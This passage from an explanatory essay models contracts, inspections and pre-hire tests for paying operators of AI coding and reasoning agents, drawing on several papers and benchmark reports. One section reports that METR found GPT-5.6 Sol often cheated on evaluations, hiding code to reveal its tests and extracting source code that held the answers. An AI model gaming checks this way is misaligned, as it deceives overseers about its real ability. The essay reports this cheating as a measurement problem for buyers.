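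The largest model in the calibration has seven billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the models companies use for difficult work. The theory assumes that the company knows what a token costs the operator, which is plausible when a specialist firm runs public models but much less plausible when a developer sells its own. It also assumes that the company learns the quality of each answer at no cost, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known solutions but not for a billing patch.

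### What a noisy check does to the bonus

An AI often evaluates AI work, and the evaluation tends to be noisy and costly, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out. Suppose that the company pays its strong agent whenever a patch passes a suite of tests, and that the suite gives the wrong result one time in five, for good and bad patches alike. An operator that works now passes 74 per cent of the time instead of 90, and one that idles passes 44 per cent of the time instead of 40. Working therefore raises the chance of payment by 30 points instead of 50, so the smallest bonus that makes working worthwhile rises from 2 to 3.33. Expected pay rises from 1.8 to 2.47, and the whole increase is rent.

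An error rate of *r* in the tests multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*r* and divides the bonus by the same factor. If the tests are wrong more than about 38 per cent of the time, the company does better to pay nothing and accept the 40 per cent of patches that work anyway.

The same reasoning applies to evaluations with many possible scores, where the company has to decide which scores to reward. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, proved that the best contract is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test asks whether the score came from the model the company wanted or from a cheaper one. Let *T* be the chance that the wanted model earns the payment, *F* the chance that the cheaper one does, and *b* the difference in cost. The contract with the lowest maximum payment uses the test with the largest *T* − *F*, and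 its payment is

*b* / (*T* − *F*).

The contract with the lowest expected payment uses the test with the smallest *F*/*T*, and on average it pays

*b* / (1 − *F*/*T*).

For the strong agent with perfect tests, *T* is 0.9, *F* is 0.4 and *b* is 1, which gives 2 and 1.8, as before. When there are several cheaper models, the test has to guard against the one that is hardest to distinguish.

With only two results, pass and fail, the contract with the lowest expected pay also has the lowest maximum pay, but with more scores these can be different contracts. Saig and colleagues worked out contracts that would get an operator to use the largest of three Llama 2 models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks on which GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest expected pay cost $4.19 per million tokens on average but paid up to $10.60, because it rewarded only the highest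 scores. The contract with the lowest maximum cost $4.73 on average and paid up to $6.16. A freelancer might turn down the riskier contract, but an operator with thousands of similar jobs can average out the risk, so workers' dislike of uncertain pay is less of a concern here.

Their results on code also show that a task's difficulty does not by itself determine the pay. The programming exercises in the MBPP benchmark are easier than those in HumanEval, but the MBPP contract cost more. The largest model had a smaller lead over the other models on the easier exercises, so a pass was weaker evidence that the operator had used the largest model.

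The same paper relaxes the assumption of known costs. If the company knows only an upper limit on the cost difference, it can set *b* to that limit, and the contract will work whatever the true costs are. On both code benchmarks this raised the payment by about 15 per cent, and on MT-Bench it raised the lowest expected pay by the same amount. (The costs were rough estimates based on electricity use.)

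### Buying a closer look only when it is worth it

A better evaluation lowers the bonus the company must pay, but it also costs money. The company cannot avoid this trade-off by taking the operator's word for the result. In Su's simulation, a bonus for claimed success barely changed the true success rate, which was 54.7 per cent with the bonus and 54.4 per cent without it, and turned the principal's net gain of 5,269 into a loss of 3,166. Verifying every task raised the true success rate to 63.2 per cent, but the principal still lost 766.

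In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and others extend the statistical contracts so that the company verifies only some of the work. The company first sees a coarse result for free. The contract fixes in advance which coarse results lead to a detailed evaluation and what the operator receives in each case.

As in the earlier example, the tests are wrong one time in five, but now an engineer can find out for certain whether a patch works, at a cost *d* per review. The table compares four contracts that each give the strong agent's operator just enough incentive to work.

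| When the engineer reviews | What earns the bonus | Bonus | Expected pay | Expected cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Passing the tests | 3.33 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Always | A working patch | 2 | 1.8 | *d* |
| After a pass | A working patch | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.74*d* |
| After a fail | A working patch | 10 | 1.8 | 0.26*d* |

Reviewing only the patches that pass the tests is cheaper than reviewing all of them and gives the same incentive. Reviewing only the failures is cheaper still, because an operator who makes an effort rarely submits a patch that fails. But a contract based on reviewing only failures pays the patch's full value of 10 in 18 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest. It also rewards an operator for deliberately making a good patch fail.

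Finding the best contract gets harder as the number of coarse results grows, because each additional one doubles the number of possible inspection plans. For any fixed plan, the best payments are the solution to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The paper's algorithm reduces the number of plans to try by using two facts. First, if the operator has *n* models to choose from, some best contract makes at most *n* − 1 different payments. Second, if an inspection never leads to a payment, the company can drop it and pay nothing for that coarse result. So the algorithm only has to try plans that inspect at most *n* − 1 coarse results. With three models and ten coarse results, that means 56 plans instead of 1,024.

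A second shortcut applies when the coarse and detailed evaluations are independent for any given model, as when the company tests the agent on a few random bugs and then on a fresh batch. If higher scores are also relatively more likely from more expensive models, then under the best contract for inducing use of the most expensive model, the company needs to inspect after at most one of the possible coarse results.

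Outside these cases the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Even getting within any fixed factor of the best payoff is NP-hard. The proof uses a network of points joined by lines. Each point stands for a coarse result, and each line stands for a way of shirking that only an inspection at one of its two ends can reveal. To deter all shirking, the company has to inspect at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest set of points that does this is a classic hard problem. These results describe the worst case. The problem is small when an operator resells only a handful of models, and a laptop was enough to solve it in the experiments.

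### What the savings amounted to

One experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to answer prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The free coarse signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. For the detailed evaluation, which cost 30 cents per answer, a person judged whether the answer was better than a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that beat the reference was worth $2 to the company.

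Under the best contract, the company pays 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it. It inspects the short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that beats the reference. The company's payoff is $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than the most it could get by inspecting every answer or none. Only 11 per cent of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspection costs about 3 cents per answer on average. The operator receives about 5 cents per answer but spends only half a cent producing it, so most of its pay is rent.

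The 14 per cent figure depends on the assumed value of an answer and on the sample of prompts. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did better in 90 per cent of the samples, by 1.5 to 21 per cent. It never did worse, because its options include always inspecting and never inspecting.

A more serious problem with this contract is that operators can control the length of an answer, and the paper acknowledges that they may tune their answers to a crude measure. On its figures, an operator who told the cheap GPT-4o mini to keep every answer under 250 characters would earn more than one who used GPT-4o honestly, as long as at least about one in ten of those short answers beat the reference. Of the answers that GPT-4o mini kept short without being told to, 39 per cent did. Forcing every answer to be short would probably lower that rate, but it would have to fall to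 about 10 per cent to remove the advantage.

The other experiment is closer to the company's problem. It used SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software bugs with tests. Cheating is also harder here, because a patch rarely passes good tests without fixing the bug. Six OpenAI models fixed between 26 and 65 per cent of the bugs. GPT-5 did best, but GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8 per cent at about an eighth of the cost. Because the gap is so small, the bonus for fixing a single bug would have to be about 17 times GPT-5's cost to stop the operator from using the smaller model. Basing payment on the results for several bugs reduces the noise.

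In the basic version, the company tries the agent on two bugs and can then pay for eight more. When testing is cheap, the best contract continues only if both initial attempts succeed. As testing becomes more expensive, the best contract continues only if both fail, much like the engineer who reviews only failed patches. When testing is expensive enough, it never continues. At one assumed price per test, the best combination was 3 initial bugs and 17 more. The operator's rent generally falls as the second batch grows, though the paper gives no single percentage saving for this experiment.

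### Inspecting at random

A company might save more by inspecting only a random fraction of the work. If it halves the chance of inspection and doubles what it pays after one, the operator's incentives stay the same and the inspection bill halves. In theory, the company could repeat this step until the bill is as close to zero as it likes, but the payments would become so large and so rare that no real company could offer the contract.

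*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* considers two restrictions that rule this out. Under the first, the company cannot commit to a frequency of inspection, so it inspects only when it benefits from doing so at the time. Under the second, an inspection can only reduce what the operator receives. Random inspection can still help under either restriction, but in the paper's example it only slightly lowers the cost of getting the operator to use the expensive model, from 6.6 to about 6.3 or 6.4.

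In *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024), an inspection can also only reduce pay, but the principal inspects the agent's action instead of its output. For an AI service, that would mean checking which model ran. In the paper's example, a success is worth 1. Good work costs the agent 0.35 and always succeeds, while middling work costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time. Doing nothing is free and succeeds one time in ten.

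Without inspection, the principal has to pay 0.5 for good work and keeps 0.5. If it always inspects, at a cost of 0.1, it can pay 0.35 and keep 0.55. Ezra and colleagues report that the principal keeps 0.61 if it still pays 0.35 but inspects at random three times in seven, but the agent would then do slightly better by doing nothing. If the principal instead pays 0.375 and inspects one time in three, the agent no longer gains by doing nothing, and the principal keeps about 0.59, which is still more than it keeps by always or never inspecting.

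### When the customer can stop at any time

All of these contracts cover a fixed amount of work, but customers who subscribe or pay as they go can stop whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that a bonus that would work for a single job can fail when customers are free to stop.

Suppose the company keeps sending the same bug to its strong agent until a patch works, then pays the bonus and stops. The operator receives exactly one bonus whether it makes an effort or idles. Effort costs it about 1.11 on average before a patch succeeds, while idling costs it nothing and makes the company wait longer. A larger bonus doesn't help, because the operator collects it either way.

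More generally, the operator prefers the weaker model whenever it costs less per success. Velasevic and colleagues give an example from a public leaderboard for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61 per cent of tasks at a cost of 27.03, or about 44 per success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 50 per cent at a cost of 8.05, or about 16 per success.

Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails for a different reason. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the run is always broken when payment is due, so the operator earns nothing and has no reason to use the better model.

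Their solution is to base the payment on all the evidence up to the moment the customer leaves. Each result changes a running score according to how much more likely it was under the good model than under the cheap one, much as the token auditor's score changes with each query. Paying in proportion to such a score gives the operator a reason to use the good model, no matter when the customer leaves. The most the company may have to pay rises with the cost of the good model, and it rises further when the two models' results are hard to tell apart.

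## What a test before hiring should measure

The contracts so far were for an agent already chosen, but a company with several candidates also has to choose between them. Hiring the one that scores highest on a test of ability can be a mistake, even if the test is accurate, because the company's gain depends on how much work the contract makes worthwhile for the operator and how much of the value the company has to give up to get that work.

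### A formula for choosing between agents

The quality curve in Sreenivas and Larson's model makes the point exact. Suppose that each operator runs a single model with ceiling *M* and threshold *t*, and that the company offers each operator the share that suits the company best, √*t*. As before, the company's payoff is then

*M*(1 − √*t*)².

A higher ceiling raises the payoff and a higher threshold lowers it. Since *t* = *c*/(*Mk*), the same payoff can also be written as

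(√*M* − √(*c*/*k*))².

Each further 1/*k* tokens cost the operator *c*/*k* and close about 63 per cent of the remaining gap between the agent's quality and its ceiling. So a good candidate has a high ceiling or gets near its ceiling cheaply, and the company can accept less of one in return for more of the other.

The table applies the formula to two models, using the token costs that Sreenivas and Larson assumed and the curves they fitted to the MATH problems.

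| | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling *M* (% correct) | 82 | 92 |
| Assumed cost per token *c* | 0.0200 | 0.0075 |
| Cost of closing 63% of the gap, *c*/*k* | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Threshold *t* | 0.052 | 0.112 |
| Company's best share | 0.227 | 0.334 |
| Tokens used per question at that share | 490 | 2,510 |
| Accuracy at that share | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| Company's payoff | 49.0 | 40.8 |

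With unlimited tokens, the DeepSeek model would be ten points more accurate than the Llama model. But it reasons at length, so its operator stops it well before it reaches its maximum accuracy, and under the contract it ends up slightly less accurate than the Llama model. The company also has to give the operator a third of the value, compared with less than a quarter for the Llama model, so it is about a fifth better off with the Llama model.

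This comparison is calculated from the paper's figures and is not one of its findings, since Sreenivas and Larson did not pair these two models. They also set the token costs themselves, and those costs favour DeepSeek. A token from its 7B model costs less than half as much as one from the 3B Llama, although larger models usually cost more to run. If tokens from both cost 0.0075, the Llama's payoff would rise to 60.8.

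DeepSeek would instead be the better hire if its tokens cost about a third less than assumed, or if correct answers were worth about 4.6 times as much relative to the cost of computing. On very valuable work, the agent with the higher ceiling, *M*, is the better hire, because *t* shrinks towards zero and the payoff approaches *M*.

The formula doesn't account for switching between models or for the tokens a model uses before it finishes any answers. An operator that could run both models would choose between them itself, but it would also pick the Llama at either share in the table. The uncounted tokens reduce the operators' profits, but both operators still make a profit at those shares, so the company's payoffs stay the same.

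### Full effort, contract effort and response to pay

A test can estimate how well an agent performs at full effort, how well it performs at the effort the contract will induce, or how much its performance changes with pay. The Llama's performance is 82 per cent at full effort and 63 per cent at the effort the contract induces. How much its performance changes with pay determines how large a share the company has to offer.

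In the running example, even if the company knows an agent's performance perfectly, it also needs to know how the agent responds to pay. The strong agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it works and 40 per cent when it idles. A newcomer does worse at either level of effort, succeeding 85 per cent of the time when it works and 10 per cent when it idles. But because idling would earn the newcomer so little, a smaller bonus is enough to make it work. Working raises its chance of success by 75 points, so the bonus needs to be only 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. The newcomer is therefore the better hire, leaving the company with 0.85 × (10 − 1.33), or about 7.37, against 7.2 with the strong agent.

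A company can estimate how an agent responds to pay by offering different terms on different batches of work. In the saturating model, accuracy at a share *a* is *M* − (*c*/*k*)/*a*, so the company can work out both *M* and *c*/*k* from the accuracy at two shares, without seeing the tokens or knowing which model ran. For example, the Llama would solve 60.9 per cent of the problems at a share of 0.2 and 71.4 per cent at 0.4, which gives *c*/*k* = 4.2 and a ceiling *M* of 82 per cent.

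With 200 questions at each share, though, noise would typically put the estimated ceiling off by about seven points, too much to tell 82 from 92 reliably. The method also relies on the curve having the right shape and the operator adjusting its budget to each offer.

### Why a vendor's benchmark run measures full effort

A vendor that runs a benchmark for publication pays for the computing itself, but a good score may bring in thousands of customers, so it has reason to spend far more per question than any one customer's contract would justify. On the fitted curves, DeepSeek would score 91 per cent and the Llama 82 with 8,000 tokens per question. With 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would score only 47, while the Llama would still score 82. If the vendor would spend only 2,000 tokens per question on the company's work, an accurate score at 8,000 would lead the company to choose the wrong model.

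The company can estimate performance at contract effort by running a trial under the real contract. It sends each candidate a batch of ordinary bugs with the usual tools and instructions, asks for no special settings, and pays the bonus it intends to pay later. The only difference should be that it checks the patches more thoroughly than usual, to find out how many work and not just how many pass.

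Suppose the company sends five bugs at a bonus of 2 and hires an agent that fixes at least three. The strong agent passes this trial 99 per cent of the time, and the weak agent passes about 6 per cent of the time because its operator idles at that bonus. In a publicity run on the same five bugs, with its operator making full effort, the weak agent would pass 68 per cent of the time. If the company planned to offer a bonus of 2.5, the weak agent's operator would also make an effort on the job, and the publicity run would be a fair guide to the agent's performance there.

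Zhang and colleagues assume that only real jobs reveal some parts of an agent's type, which would give real jobs another advantage over an exam. The main weakness of a trial is that an operator that recognises it may spend more on it than on later work.

### How far test conditions move a score

Even when an agent tries hard, its score depends on how the tester sets up the test. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can remember between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

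| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

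The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

The costs also matter to a company deciding how to pay. In the Provider Adapter, each step up in the reasoning setting made the whole run cheaper. An operator that turned reasoning off to save money would have spent about $6,100 more than at the maximum setting and got a slightly lower score. So a setting labelled "effort" may not measure effort in the economic sense, which is whatever costs the operator more. When the better setting is also cheaper, the company doesn't need to offer a bonus for it.

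Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to selection errors. Many reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, as it admits, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. On that harness Astra's lead is about 55 points instead of 92, and a buyer would use the size of the lead to judge how much extra to pay.

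Part of Sol's low score was also due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI concludes that buyers should rely on tests that use its production settings. It has an interest in that advice because the settings are features of its own interface, but the advice is sound for a company that will use the model through that interface. A company that plans to connect the model to its own software, which may discard the reasoning between steps, would learn more from results on the Standard harness. ARC Prize intends to publish both sets of results.

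Scoring rules can matter even more. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. For example, in some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

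| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and Sol's rank depends on which one is used. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks.

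A company testing an agent before hiring has good reason to count cheating as failure. A patch that passes by exploiting the tests would earn the operator a bonus and leave the bug in place. Excluding attempts that involve cheating removes the tasks that tempt the agent to cheat, and in METR's evaluation it left no data for several informative long tasks. The company should also record separately how often the agent cheats, as evidence about its aims. METR believes that this rate depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, which is another reason to test with the company's own instructions.

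### When the test and the job differ in kind

A test can match the job's budget, harness and scoring rules and still contain the wrong kind of work. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models designed evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A high score on problems with automatic checks is therefore decent evidence that an agent can repair a bug that has good tests, but weaker evidence that it can decide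 how to redesign the billing system.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark results suggest. He attributes the gap to the benchmark's bias towards tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. Naam is arguing against forecasts of rapid progress, and such a gap could also have other causes, including smaller budgets in everyday use. The cause matters to a company about to hire, because paying more could fix a small budget but would not make an agent better at messy work.

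The scale of a score can mislead too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company comparing two agents with horizons of 3 and 30 minutes could easily overestimate the difference in their abilities.

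### Matching agents to tasks in a market

Testing every candidate on every kind of job would be expensive, so a large market would need a way to share the results. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes one intended for both human and AI principals.

In the proposed process, the principal first divides the task until it can verify each part, for example with automated tests or a formal proof. It then writes a specification for each part that covers the agent's role, its resource limits, how often it must report progress and which certifications it needs to get the job.

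The next step is to match tasks with agents. The simplest way would be a central register of agents' skills and past completion rates, but Tomašev and colleagues think it is unlikely to scale. They prefer decentralised market hubs, where principals advertise tasks and agents or people submit bids. The principal checks the bidders' skills against digital certificates, may negotiate with them, and accepts the most favourable bid. A smart contract, which is an agreement enforced by software, then sets out the performance required, how it will be verified and the penalties for a breach.

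Certificates are only a minimum requirement in this scheme. The principal would also assess the agent's current state, including its available computing power, budget, workload and remaining context space. During the job, the principal would keep updating its estimates of success, time and cost, and would move the work to another agent if that agent became a sufficiently better choice. These checks come closer than a certificate to measuring performance at contract effort, because a capable agent with a small budget may do poor work. Tomašev and colleagues also agree with the selection formula in spirit, since they want the principal to balance quality against cost, speed, risk and privacy instead of choosing the most accurate agent.

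The evidence for this is indirect. Tomašev and colleagues draw on research about human organisations and earlier multi-agent systems and present a design, but they don't run experiments comparing market hubs with registers or certified agents with uncertified ones. They cite several studies in which AI models were overconfident even when wrong, which gives principals a reason to want certificates instead of relying on what agents claim in their bids.

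A certificate would need to record more than a score, since 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent are both accurate scores for Astra. It would need to state the model, the harness, the budget and how cheating was treated, and the principal would still need some assurance that the operator ran the same model on the job. The issuer would also have to be independent. METR tested Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

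Matching an agent to a task requires negotiation, a contract, verification and computing by the principal. Tomašev and colleagues expect this overhead to outweigh the benefits for tasks that are short, predictable and low-stakes. For one small bug in the billing code, the company might do better to skip the bids and certificates.

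## How a better test changes the pay, and when each is worth buying

Testing candidates and paying bonuses both cost money. The company with the billing bug can buy a test, pay a bonus, do both or do neither, but it has to make the two decisions together. The best bonus depends on what share of the agents it hires are strong, which the test determines. The bonus in turn determines which agents work, and so how much more a strong agent is worth than a weak one.

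### The best single bonus for a mixed pool

In the running example, a strong agent works for a bonus of 2 and a weak one for a bonus of 2.5. A company that doesn't know which it is getting needs to consider only bonuses of 0, 2 and 2.5. Any other bonus costs more than the next lower one of these three without changing either agent's behaviour. Dütting and colleagues use the same reasoning for a single agent, where the best share to offer is always one at which the agent changes its action.

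Let *s* be the share of strong agents. At a bonus of 2, the company keeps 8 from each working patch. A patch works with probability 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), because the weak agents idle. Multiplying this probability by 8 gives the middle row of the table.

| Bonus | Who works | Company's payoff | If half are strong | If 90% are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 2 + 2*s* | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Strong agents | 1.6 + 5.6*s* | 4.4 | 6.64 |
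| 2.5 | Everyone | 4.5 + 2.25*s* | 5.625 | 6.525 |

When half the agents are strong, the best bonus is 2.5. It overpays each strong agent by 0.45 on average, but it gets the weak ones to work, which raises the payoff from each weak agent by 2.9, from 1.6 to 4.5. The overpayment outweighs this gain only when more than about 87 per cent of the agents are strong. At that share, *s*, the two bonuses give the same payoff because 0.45*s* = 2.9(1 − *s*).

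Offering both bonuses and letting each agent choose would not help the company, because every agent would choose 2.5. To make a strong agent accept 2, the company would have to add a fixed fee of 0.45, which is exactly what the smaller bonus saves, and weak agents would then also take the fee and idle. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) similarly finds that, with two possible outcomes, separating the types costs so much that the principal prefers a single contract.

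### What the test is worth

The test from the running example, which 90 per cent of strong agents and 10 per cent of weak ones pass, raises the strong share from 0.5 to 0.9. This is above the 87 per cent threshold for lowering the bonus, so the best bonus falls from 2.5 to 2, and the payoff rises from 5.625 to 6.64. The weak agents who pass the test no longer make an effort at the lower bonus, so 83 per cent of patches work, compared with 87 per cent if the bonus had stayed at 2.5. The extra failures cost the company 0.4 per patch, but the lower bonus saves it 0.515.

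The test is therefore worth 1.015 per hire. Half the candidates pass, so the company tests two for each one it hires, and the test is worth buying if it costs less than about 0.51 per candidate. The limit is the same if the company tests only one candidate and takes an untested one when that candidate fails.

That limit is low. Suppose the test consists of five old bugs and the company reimburses the operator for its effort on each. The test then costs 5 per candidate, and the job would need about ten patches on the same terms for the company to recover the cost of testing.

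The limit also assumes that the company can turn candidates away. If it has only one candidate and must hire that candidate, the test is worth just 0.06, because the company can use the result only to choose between offering 2 after a pass and 2.5 after a fail.

The next table varies the test's accuracy, which is both the share of strong agents that pass and the share of weak agents that fail.

| Accuracy | Best bonus after a pass | Payoff before testing costs | Gain per hire | Highest price worth paying per test |
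|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 5.85 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 6.30 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 2 | 6.64 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 2 | 6.92 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 2 | 7.20 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

Below 87 per cent accuracy, each percentage point adds about 0.02 to the payoff. Above that, each point adds about 0.06, because a weak agent that gets through now idles and does more damage. Improving a good test can therefore be worth more than improving a mediocre one. The company could also give a second test to agents that pass the first. If the two tests err independently, the second is worth buying at up to about 0.30 per candidate. Two batches of similar bugs given to the same AI model would probably not err independently, so the real figure is lower.

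Lowering the bonus after the test is riskier than it looks from these payoffs. Cutting it from 2.5 to 2 raises the company's payoff by only 0.115. If the strong agent turned out to need slightly more than 2, nobody would work and the payoff would drop to 3.04. The company would have to be about 97 per cent sure that 2 was enough for the cut to be worthwhile. It could set the bonus slightly above 2 for safety, but at about 2.14 the gain disappears.

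The lower bonus also gives the operator more reason to swap in a weak agent after the test. The swap is profitable if the cheaper model saves more than 0.4, compared with more than 0.75 when the bonus is 2.5. A company that can't verify which model is running may do better to keep the higher bonus.

### A smaller bonus does not make the tools substitutes

In the running example, the better test and the bonus are complements, even though the better test led to a smaller bonus. Two tools are complements if having one increases what the other adds, and substitutes if having one reduces it. Without bonuses, the test raises the payoff from 3 to 3.8, a gain of 0.8. When the bonus is set at its best level both with and without the test, the gain is 1.015. Similarly, being able to pay a bonus adds 2.625 to the payoff without the test and 2.84 with it.

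The table compares the running example with two other invented cases. It gives success rates for an agent that works and for one that idles. Effort still costs 1, and the test is the same in all three cases. In the third case only one candidate in ten is strong, so the test raises the strong share only to 0.5.

| Case | Strong agent | Weak agent | Neither tool | Test only | Bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
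| Running example | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 3 | 3.8 | 5.63 | 6.64 |
| Effort closes the gap | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 5 | 7.4 | 7.29 | 7.4 |
| Strong agents are rare | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

In the second case, the strong agent does well without trying, and the weak one catches up completely if it tries. The test adds 2.4 without bonuses but only about 0.11 with them, because a bonus of 1.43 already gets weak agents to succeed 90 per cent of the time. After the test, the company is better off paying no bonus, since a strong agent would need a bonus of 10, the full value of the patch, to raise its success rate from 80 to 90 per cent. Selection and incentives are substitutes here, so the company should buy whichever is cheaper.

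(There is an oddity in this case. A weak agent with a bonus does better than a strong agent without one, so on paper the company would gain more, about 0.34, by hiring candidates that fail the test. But any operator can make its agent fail. The failures would soon include strong agents whose operators wanted the bonus.)

In the third case, screening makes a bonus worth paying. When one agent in ten is strong, the best bonus is zero. A bonus of 2 would get only the strong agents to work, and the company would also pay it whenever an idle weak agent succeeded, so its payoff would drop from 3.1 to 2.88. Getting the weak agents to work would take a bonus of 5, which would lower the payoff even further. Once screening raises the share of strong agents to half, a bonus of 2 increases the payoff from 3.5 to 4.8.

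A company in this position could easily reject both the test and the bonus if it considered them separately, even though they are worth buying together. Only 18 per cent of candidates pass, so the company tests between five and six for each hire. If each test costs 0.2, testing costs about 1.11 per hire. The test alone adds only 0.4, which is less than it costs, and the bonus alone adds nothing. Together they add 1.7, leaving a net gain of about 0.59 after the cost of testing.

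### The condition behind the three cases

These cases differ in whether ability raises or lowers the return to effort. In the first and third, effort adds more to a strong agent's chance of success than to a weak one's, which widens the gap between them and makes it more important to hire the strong one. In the second, effort adds far more to the weak agent's chance.

Widening the gap is not quite enough for the tools to be complements, because the company has to hand over part of the value as a bonus. Write *v* for the value of a working patch, *b* for a bonus that gets both types to work, *G*₁ for the gap in success rates when both work and *G*₀ for the gap when both idle. Raising the strong share by a small amount *d* adds *vG*₀*d* without a bonus and (*v* − *b*)*G*₁*d* with it. If *b* is the best bonus before the test, the tools are complements whenever

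(*v* − *b*)*G*₁ > *vG*₀.

In the running example, the two sides of the condition are 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.25 and 10 × 0.2 = 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the company can also change the bonus after the test, which can raise the test's value but never lower it.

Suppose instead that effort raised the chance of success equally for strong and weak agents. Strong agents might succeed with probability 0.9 with effort and 0.5 without it, and weak agents with probability 0.6 and 0.2. Effort then adds 0.4 for both types, so both need a bonus of 2.5. The test is worth 1.2 without bonuses and 0.9 with them. The test and the bonuses are mild substitutes because, when bonuses are paid, a quarter of the extra value that a strong agent produces goes to its operator.

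These results assume just two types of agent and two levels of effort. With many types, the best bonus would usually change gradually as the pool improved, with no jump at 87 per cent. If effort were a token budget of any size, a lower bonus would make weak agents work less without stopping them altogether. The results also assume that the company knows all four success rates, which it would have to estimate from trials. The comparison between *G*₁ and *G*₀ is more likely to hold under these changes than any particular price.

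### Does ability raise the return to effort for AI agents?

The answer seems to depend on how hard the task is. Su models an AI agent's chance of success with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Capability, thinking depth and effort add to a total, task difficulty subtracts from it, and the curve converts the total into a probability. The curve is steepest at 50 per cent, so extra effort raises an agent's chance of success most when that chance is near 50 per cent.

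Suppose effort adds 2 to the log-odds of success. On a hard task, it might raise a weak agent's chance of success from 10 to 45 per cent and a strong agent's from 30 to 76, widening the gap between them from 20 points to 31. On an easy task, it might raise the weak agent's chance from 50 to 88 per cent and the strong agent's from 90 to 98.5, narrowing the gap from 40 points to about 10. If the logistic curve is right, tests and bonuses should tend to be complements on hard work, and effort should make the choice of agent matter less on easy work.

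Su assumes this curve as a compact way to express diminishing returns and doesn't estimate it from data. The experiment with real models is little help here, because the small model already succeeded at most of the tasks.

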